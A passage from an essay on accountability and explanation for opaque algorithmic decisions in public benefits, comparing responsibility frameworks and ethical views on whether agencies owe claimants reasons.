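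The tracing condition is harder for the council to meet. The case worker expects to answer for the decision but believes the model has already ruled out innocent explanations. The data scientists know that it hasn't, but they regard the decision as the case worker's. The manager who approved the model could meet both parts of the condition by reading the test results and accepting responsibility for the consequences. The American rule that a named official must sign to accept a system's risk secures only one part, because a signature shows that the official expects to be answerable but not that they understood the assessment.

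The phrase "in a position to understand" can also be abused. A council could put a 90-page manual on a shared drive and claim that every case worker was in a position to understand the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject this, because they want people to be capable and motivated in practice. In their example, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them act as they ought to. The pilot relies on engineers and inspectors, so designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Similarly, a case worker who can't judge a file in four minutes should say so, and managers should make it safe to do so.

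### Does envelopment provide this control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that designers can also gain control by simplifying a machine's surroundings, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists. This is the same idea as envelopment. Robbins explicitly links envelopment to meaningful human control, writing that people can consider machines to be under such control only once they know enough to envelop them.

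The argument behind this seems to be that tracing requires somebody to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have, but not how it reaches each result. Knowing the five properties of an envelope gives people much of that understanding, so they can keep the system out of situations where it would do harm. On this reasoning, an opaque system can be under meaningful human control.

However, "only then" makes envelopment necessary for control, not sufficient. Robbins acknowledges this at the end of the paper and leaves open whether an enveloped machine's operation is under meaningful human control. In the doctoral thesis *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) says that envelopment goes some way towards meeting the tracing condition. Robbins adds three requirements for security agencies: they should collect training data in ways compatible with liberal democratic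 values, be open enough for the public to help legitimise what they delegate to AI, and not delegate outputs that need an explanation.

The modest version of the claim is convincing for the people who set the limits. If the council documents its training data, it may notice that the data contain nothing about hospital stays. It can then exclude people with recent hospital records, or prevent the model from recommending stops at all. If it notices the omission and does nothing, it can't later claim that it didn't know. Documenting an envelope can therefore make senior staff more blameworthy. That is a good reason for others to insist on it, though it may also be one reason for senior staff to avoid it.

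Envelopment does much less for the case worker. None of the five properties concerns what the case worker knows, how much time they have, or whether they can refuse. The council might even list "a person approves every stop" as one of its limits, and so rely on someone it has done nothing to equip. To give the case worker real control, the council could display a warning that the model has no information about illness, allow time to phone the claimant, and let staff reject a recommendation without permission.

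In other work, Robbins asks what people should delegate to machines. *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) proposes that machines should only describe. Software could label someone in an image as "solitary" and "loitering", which a human can verify. A human would then decide whether the person in the image was "suspicious", because that word also expresses a negative judgement. *What machines shouldn't do* (Robbins, 2025) adds that nobody can measure how effective a machine is at making such evaluations. By this standard, the council's model should not recommend stopping a benefit. It could report that a claimant has not answered two letters and leave the case worker to find out why.

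Having the system describe a case instead of recommending a decision would probably help, because the case worker would have to reach a decision instead of agreeing with one. But descriptions can also steer people. A screen that lists two unanswered letters and a missed appointment, without mentioning that the client was in hospital, may lead to the same decision as a recommendation would. Some outputs don't fit either category. A fraud score predicts something that investigators can sometimes establish, so an agency can partly measure its accuracy, but calling something fraud involves a judgement about intent. The distinction is a useful rule of thumb for designers, but it is not enough to show that anyone is in control.

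### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The council's case worker is an obvious candidate, since their name is on the decision.

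Robbins's thesis reaches a similar conclusion from the biases of people who check a machine's output. It repeats an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which software recommends a drone strike on people loading a truck. They are loading hay, but the operator, who expects to see terrorists, believes they are loading rifles. Robbins thinks it is "disingenuous" to hold such operators morally and legally responsible after a critical failure.

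A responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, can lead to a moral crumple zone, where somebody takes too much of the blame. An organisation under pressure to find a culprit may settle on whoever made the last click. *The decision no one authored*, an essay on generative and decision-support systems, warns that meaningful human control may identify a traceable person who never exercised the relevant judgement, and so produce a scapegoat. The tracing condition requires more than a name, but an agency that treats it as a form to fill in could easily end up with a scapegoat.

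Some officials who get the blame are partly at fault. If the hospital letter was in the file and the case worker had time to read it but approved the stop anyway, the case worker deserves some blame. An inquiry should ask what the case worker knew, how long they had and what would have happened if they had refused. It should put similar questions to the manager who allowed four minutes per file.

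### Blame, liability and the duties to answer and repair

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The table separates four kinds of responsibility that the man in the example might care about.

| Kind | What it depends on | In the housing case | Can the agency bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | A wrong choice by someone with enough knowledge and control | Possibly the manager who set the workload, possibly nobody | Disputed |
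| Liability | What the law specifies, sometimes without any fault | Compensation for losing the flat | Yes for compensation, while criminal liability varies by country |
| Duty to answer | A part in what happened, and a body entitled to ask about it | Explaining why the council chose the model and its limits | Yes, through named officials |
| Duty to repair | A connection to the harm, and the means to put it right | Restoring the benefit, helping him find a home, checking similar cases | Yes, usually better than any individual |

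Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A parliament can therefore close a gap in liability by making agencies pay for harm even when no one was at fault. That would still leave a gap in blame, because punishing an official who lacked real control would be unfair, and prosecutors might struggle to convict one.

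Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, society bears the cost through taxes and insurance. A public agency is well suited to spreading costs this way because taxpayers already fund it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, for example, parents don't have to identify the official who made the mistake to receive the minimum payment.

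An agency can also have a duty to answer, even for an opaque model, because it can explain its own choices. But it relies on people to do so. If it doesn't appoint someone with the records and authority to explain those choices, the problem of many hands will recur at the hearing, and each witness will refer questions to another department.

Whether an organisation can deserve blame is more controversial. A council's decision-making procedures outlast its staff, so it seems reasonable to say that the council itself acted badly. But it has no conscience, and a fine would come out of the budget for its tenants' services. A court or parliament can condemn the council's decisions and order changes without settling this question.

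A stronger objection to institutional responsibility is that managers may take less care if the money isn't theirs. Agencies should therefore also hold individuals accountable for particular decisions, such as the choice of a threshold or a workload, and discipline those who were careless. They shouldn't wait for that process to finish before repairing the harm. The council can restore the man's benefit and help him find a home this week, even if it takes a year to find out whether anyone was to blame.

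## Is a reliable system enough, or does the state owe people reasons?

Even an agency that repairs its mistakes must choose which system to use. Suppose a benefits agency must decide 100,000 claims with one of two models. An opaque model would get 10,000 claims wrong and an explainable one 13,000, but only the explainable model gives claimants reasons they can examine. Rudin doubts that agencies often face this trade-off with this kind of data. When they do, a good accuracy record can justify using the opaque model to approve claims or select files for checking. It is a poor justification for refusing a claim unless an official can also find a lawful reason in the person's file.

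If the opaque model refuses 30,000 claims and 60% of each model's mistakes are wrongful refusals, the opaque model wrongly refuses 6,000 people and the explainable one 7,800. The other mistakes are payments to people who don't qualify.

### When a good record is enough

Consequentialists judge a choice by its results, so they start with the 3,000 fewer mistakes. They can draw good examples from medicine, where it matters more that a treatment works than that anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Surgeons, by contrast, long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

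*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* responds to writers who say that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and counts this preference in favour of interpretability. A consequentialist can accept the point, because a model that staff ignore doesn't help anyone, however accurate it is.

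Consequentialists also have to count what happens after the decision. If appeals correct 8% of the opaque model's wrongful refusals, as in the earlier example, 5,520 people remain wrongly refused. The explainable model would match that only if its reasons helped correct about 29% of its 7,800 wrongful refusals. Even if every wrongly refused person could see the mistake and 80% of appeals succeeded, more than a third of those people would have to appeal. That seems unlikely unless the agency offers a lot of help or uses each successful appeal to find similar cases. Judged only by the number of wrongful refusals left uncorrected, the opaque model is probably better.

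But why should anyone believe a particular result from a model they can't follow? Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of such a process:

- developers have checked it against known solutions and experimental data
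- its results don't depend on quirks of the model
- similar systems have a good history
- experts have assessed it

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning across the sciences. It calls the view externalist because the justification doesn't depend on showing the algorithm's inner workings. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Durán's later list of indicators includes the social processes by which communities come to accept a system. A public agency should give this indicator little weight, since officials accepted Robodebt for years.

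Reliability also depends on which cases people count. Suppose 5,000 of the claimants are self-employed and the opaque model gets only 60% of their claims right. The model can still get about 92% of the other claims right, and 90% overall. A self-employed claimant who hears that the system is 90% reliable would be misled about their own claim, even though the figure is accurate. Reliabilism therefore requires the agency to test the model on the kinds of people it will judge, and to say where it performs badly.

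Durán and Jongsma don't think an algorithm's reliability settles what to do. In one of their examples, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at higher risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors can both believe the prediction and, out of caution, act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. The gap is wider in a benefits office, where claimants have no equivalent of the doctor's conversation with the patient unless the agency provides one.

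### What the refused claimant lacks

Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat others merely as means. Kantians often take this to require that those who exercise power over a person treat them as someone who can understand reasons and answer them. On this view, the opaque model is a problem for the 24,000 people it rightly refuses as well as the 6,000 it wrongly refuses, because neither group is given reasons to understand or answer. Telling them that the system is usually right doesn't explain their own refusals, because it only describes how the system performs across a large group of files.

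Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Kant. The argument starts from people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers the ability to have a say in the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need these abilities most in hierarchical institutions they can't avoid, such as a benefits office. A right to explanation exists if it protects a serious and widespread interest from a real threat, nothing else protects that interest equally well, and the burden is tolerable.

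Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show why evidence alone isn't enough. Behm, an American, applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that information to file a discrimination complaint. Most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer in the family, and wouldn't see what was objectionable about the test unless somebody told them why the employer thought it was relevant.

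Vredenburgh argues that claimants have a right to learn the relevant rules in general terms, why those rules are appropriate, and what people can usually do to meet them. Vredenburgh doesn't ask for the calculation behind each decision. Claimants should also have free help from experts, which case workers used to provide. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a case worker who could tell them which signature was missing.

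A simple explanation of a complex model may be wrong, and an accurate one may be useless to a claimant. For Vredenburgh, the explanation people are owed depends on the stakes. If an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, and people have no opportunity to understand how to meet its rules, the right to explanation rules out an opaque procedure. If it distributes other valuable benefits, rougher explanations may be enough. Benefit claims concern entitlements, so in the 100,000-claim case the agency would have to use the explainable model or find another way to give claimants reasons.

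### Could the claimants reasonably object?

Vredenburgh borrows the test of tolerable cost from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an arrangement must be justifiable to each person affected. Scanlon doesn't simply weigh the sum of many people's small gains against one person's large loss, so the 3,000 fewer mistakes aren't enough to decide the question.

The result depends on when people can object. Before the agency decides any claims, everyone can see that the opaque model lowers their average risk of a mistake from 13% to 10%, and many would reasonably choose it. Afterwards, someone wrongly refused by the opaque model can complain both of losing the money and of being unable to find out why, while someone wrongly refused by the explainable model at least knows what to dispute. If individual complaints are compared at this stage, the first person's seems stronger.

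The figure of 3,000 is also a net figure, so it leaves out some of the people who lose out. Suppose both models get the same 8,000 claims wrong, the explainable model gets another 5,000 wrong, and the opaque model gets a different 2,000 wrong. Choosing the opaque model spares 5,000 people a mistake but imposes one on 2,000 others, none of whom agreed to the exchange. This doesn't rule out the choice, since the explainable model would also impose mistakes on people who hadn't agreed to it. But an agency that chooses the more accurate system for everyone's benefit owes something extra to the people who are worse off under it, such as continued payments during an appeal and a quick second review by someone who hasn't seen the first result.

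Public-reason theories, which John Rawls did much to develop, hold that the state should justify its rules on grounds that all citizens can reasonably accept, even when they disagree deeply about religion and morality. A claimant who thinks the savings limit for a benefit is too low may still accept that exceeding it is the right kind of ground for refusal. Some online lenders have used how applicants use capital letters as a sign of creditworthiness. A benefit model that relied on a pattern like that might predict eligibility quite well, but many citizens would reject the pattern as a ground for refusing someone money for rent. An agency using an opaque model may not even know whether the model relies on such a pattern.

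Public reason can't settle every dispute about models, because reasonable people disagree about whether it is fair to judge someone by statistics about others and about which fairness measure to use. It is still useful in practice because it requires the agency to state these choices publicly before using the model. A model's track record can also serve as a public justification, provided outsiders can see how the agency measured it.

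### Power that people can check

Republican theories, as developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, treat freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave couldn't stop him. A benefits agency similarly dominates its claimants if it can change its model, threshold or data whenever it likes and nobody can stop it. Ninety per cent accuracy doesn't change that, and neither do reasons if the claimant can't use them to challenge the decision. Republicans could even choose an opaque model over an explainable one if an independent tribunal could examine each disputed claim afresh, the agency had to pay the claimant in the meantime, and parliament could withdraw the system.

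Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, also discusses power but treats explanation as essential to it. Power is legitimate when those who hold it stay within proper limits and follow proper procedures, and they have authority when the political community has authorised them. Citizens must be able to tell whether both conditions are met. In one example, a town uses a computer to choose 1,000 special litter constables in secret and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot tell whether the order is genuine. Lazar thinks the town has not given the constables any authority.

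On this account, the agency owes explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person refused. It must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules the model applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the result, and who approved the model. It can often do this for the system as a whole. An agency that fears fraudsters will exploit the details can explain them privately to elected representatives, so DWP's reasons for withholding information from claimants wouldn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

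Lazar also answers the argument from medicine. Doctors can test a diagnostic system in trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Government models often lack all three advantages. There may be no independent record of the right answer, and the agency may want to save money that the claimant needs. In the 100,000-claim case, the 90% may measure only how well the model imitates officials' past decisions.

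The table shows which control each view supports most directly.

| View | Question about the two models | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Which leaves less harm after appeals and corrections? | Tests before use and audits of outcomes |
| Kantian | Can the claimant understand the refusal and answer it? | A case worker who gives reasons and listens |
| Contractualist | Could anyone affected reasonably reject the arrangement? | Explanations with free expert help |
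| Public reason | Are the grounds acceptable to citizens with different values? | Published impact assessments |
| Republican | Can the people under this power stop its misuse? | Appeals to a body that can overturn decisions |
| Lazar | Can citizens tell whether the agency has the authority it claims? | Registers and records of who approved what |

Some of these views support the same control for different reasons, and the reason affects how an agency should design it. Consequentialists want audits because they reveal errors, so a confidential audit would be enough if managers acted on it. Lazar's argument requires that citizens or their representatives can learn the audit's result. Kantians and republicans both want appeals. For a Kantian, a hearing has value even if the claimant loses, because somebody has listened and replied. A republican would see little point in a hearing before an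 official who can't change the decision.

### Robbins's moles, loans and no-fly lists

Robbins accepts an opaque program that classifies moles but not one that refuses loans, sets prison sentences or puts people on a no-fly list. Robbins argues that the last three decisions harm people, and that a refusal without an explanation is arbitrary. But a wrong answer about a mole can kill the patient, as Robbins would presumably agree, so the seriousness of the decision can't explain the difference.

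A better explanation for much of the division is whether anyone can check the result. A laboratory can examine the mole, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaired their finances and paid on time, and a man barred from a flight can't prove that it would have been safe with him aboard. Yet a bank could test its model without giving any refused applicant a reason, by lending to a random sample of the people the model would refuse and measuring how many repay.

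The relationship between the parties also matters. The patient and the dermatologist want the same thing, and the patient can decline surgery or ask another doctor. A person on a no-fly list faces an authority that acts against their wishes and that they can't leave. This difference seems to matter more than the subject. If a public health service used the mole program to deny patients a biopsy, they would have a claim to reasons even though the program and its accuracy were unchanged. If a benefits agency used an opaque model to find people who weren't receiving money they were owed, hardly anyone would demand an explanation before accepting the money.

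The most defensible principle therefore seems to be that people can rely on an opaque result they can test or decline, but an institution needs reasons when it uses such a result to deny someone something they may be entitled to. This principle fits the examples and Lazar's reply about medicine, though Robbins doesn't state it. It leaves hard cases between the two, such as a patient who could ask for a second opinion but can't afford one.

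### Can a case worker supply the reason?

The Danish Business Authority's signature check suggests a way to have both accuracy and reasons. The opaque model could approve claims by itself, while case workers would examine each of its 30,000 proposed refusals. If they found a lawful reason in the file, such as savings above the limit, the agency would refuse the claim and give that reason. Otherwise, it would pay the claim. At ten minutes a file, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff for a year, which is not much for an agency with 100,000 claims.

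Such a reason meets most of the demand. The claimant can dispute it with a bank statement, and a tribunal can decide whether it is true without examining the model. This works best for rules about plain facts. It works badly for a no-fly list, where the case worker may find nothing in the file except the prediction that someone is dangerous. The case worker can still sign the decision, but then has no independent reason to give for it.

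The arrangement can also fail in an office with clear rules. A case worker who knows that the model recommended refusal may keep looking until they find a technical ground, such as a form that arrived a day late. The agency could borrow DWP's precaution and mix in unmarked claims that the model would approve. If case workers found grounds to refuse 15% of those claims, their reasons would reflect how hard they had looked more than anything about the claimants. Even a sound reason doesn't explain why the agency examined this claim so closely and not another. That question concerns the system as a whole, so Lazar's kind of explanation, backed by an audit, is better suited to answer it.

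### Do officials give their real reasons?

People often decide first and find reasons later. If officials do this too, it may seem unfair to hold a model to a standard of honesty that nobody can expect staff to meet. Lazar replies that legitimacy doesn't depend on knowing what an official privately thought, since an institution can still show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike.

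This reply works well when the reason is a fact that makes the refusal lawful. "Your savings are £2,000 over the limit" is true or false regardless of the official's motives. It works less well when staff have discretion. An official who dislikes migrants might enforce a deadline strictly against them and overlook it for others, and each refusal letter would still be accurate. Only an audit would expose the pattern, so an agency that gives reasons still needs audits.

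Explanations of models are also only approximations. Engineers often build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and use it to explain the decision. If the two models agree on 95% of the agency's 100,000 claims, the explanations for the other 5,000 come from a model that would have decided the other way. The agency can at least find those claims and send them to staff. It is harder to find the claims where the two models agree for different reasons, and a claimant might then spend months correcting a detail that did not affect the decision.

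Durán and Jongsma object that the explaining tool may also be opaque, in which case it only moves the problem. This objection is hard to square with their reliabilism, because if a good record can justify trust in an opaque diagnosis, a good record of matching the model should also justify some trust in an opaque explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. It is less certain that approximations help claimants, who usually have nothing like a clinician's medical knowledge to check them against. Agencies should at least label approximations as such and never present them as the legal reason for a refusal.

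### Is there a right to an explanation at all?

The philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases. They argue that explanations of single decisions, explanations required by public reason and explanations of whole systems are each superfluous, impossible to obtain or a worse way of securing what people need. They also see a double standard, since governments don't have to explain comparable decisions in other areas of policy. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

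Their challenge raises the question of what an explanation adds once an agency has audits and appeals. It may add little when the problem is a faulty general rule, such as Robodebt's averaging, which an audit could have exposed. But Vredenburgh points out that campaigners helped people correct their debts by publicising the averaging method.

In benefits work, however, mistakes that only an explanation would reveal may not be rare. Many mistakes concern one person's circumstances, such as a flatmate whom the agency has recorded as a partner. An audit of a few hundred files will probably miss that mistake. Only the claimant can easily spot it, and only if told that the agency believes they live with a partner. Without that information, a right of appeal is of little use. Nobody seems to have measured what share of wrongful refusals only an explanation would catch. An agency could find out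 by giving half of its refused claimants a specific reason and the other half a general notice, with the same right of appeal for both, though it would have to reopen the second group's cases afterwards.

Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right that there is no general right to an explanation, agencies may still have good reason to explain particular kinds of decision. European and national laws already require explanations in some cases, and the moral argument for explaining a refused benefit is stronger than for most uses of AI.

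### Governing opacity by role

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) offers a compromise called LoBOX ("Lack of Belief: Opacity and eXplainability"). It separates accidental opacity, from causes such as poor documentation or secrecy, from opacity built into a complex model. Under LoBOX, an agency should reduce the accidental kind, limit the use of models that remain opaque, and then ask people to rely on institutions such as auditors and appeal bodies. Complaints and audit results can send a system back to an earlier stage.

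The information people receive depends on their role. In the 100,000-claim case, developers would get technical diagnostics, auditors would get test results and records, and claimants would get a plain account of the outcome and how to challenge it. This is sensible because a list of model weights would not help someone facing eviction. Setting bounds on an opaque model also resembles envelopment, but with more attention to who needs which information.

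Herrera and Calderón illustrate the first stage with a welfare agency that sends out rejections without explanation. After an audit, it adds specific reasons, references to the rules and a way to appeal. The agency can fix the problem this way because the missing reasons were an avoidable fault. Their loan example is closer to the hard case. Explanations vary widely between similar applicants, who can't make use of them, and marginalised applicants do worse. The regulator responds by requiring published figures on who gets approved, regular audits, an ombudsperson and recertification before updates, but the banks still use the same kind of model to refuse people.

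Vredenburgh's argument would require more than this for an entitlement, because an ombudsperson doesn't make the procedure acceptable if people can't understand how to meet the rules. Republicans would also be wary of talk of delegating trust, because they want claimants to have power over the agency whether or not they trust it. After the childcare benefits affair, a Dutch parent might reasonably want to see evidence before making what Herrera and Calderón call a "leap of faith". They acknowledge that trust in institutions varies between countries, but it also varies within them, and people who depend on benefits may have the least reason to trust institutions.

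Herrera and Calderón describe LoBOX as a conceptual proposal that is not yet fully operational, and their scenarios are illustrations, so there is no evidence of how it performs. It also lacks a clear rule for refusing to deploy a system. In their university admissions example, the institution suspends automatic essay scoring only after appeals and audits reveal problems, when it has already turned applicants away. A benefits agency could set the limit earlier by deciding, before using the model, that it will pay any claim staff can't find a lawful reason to refuse.
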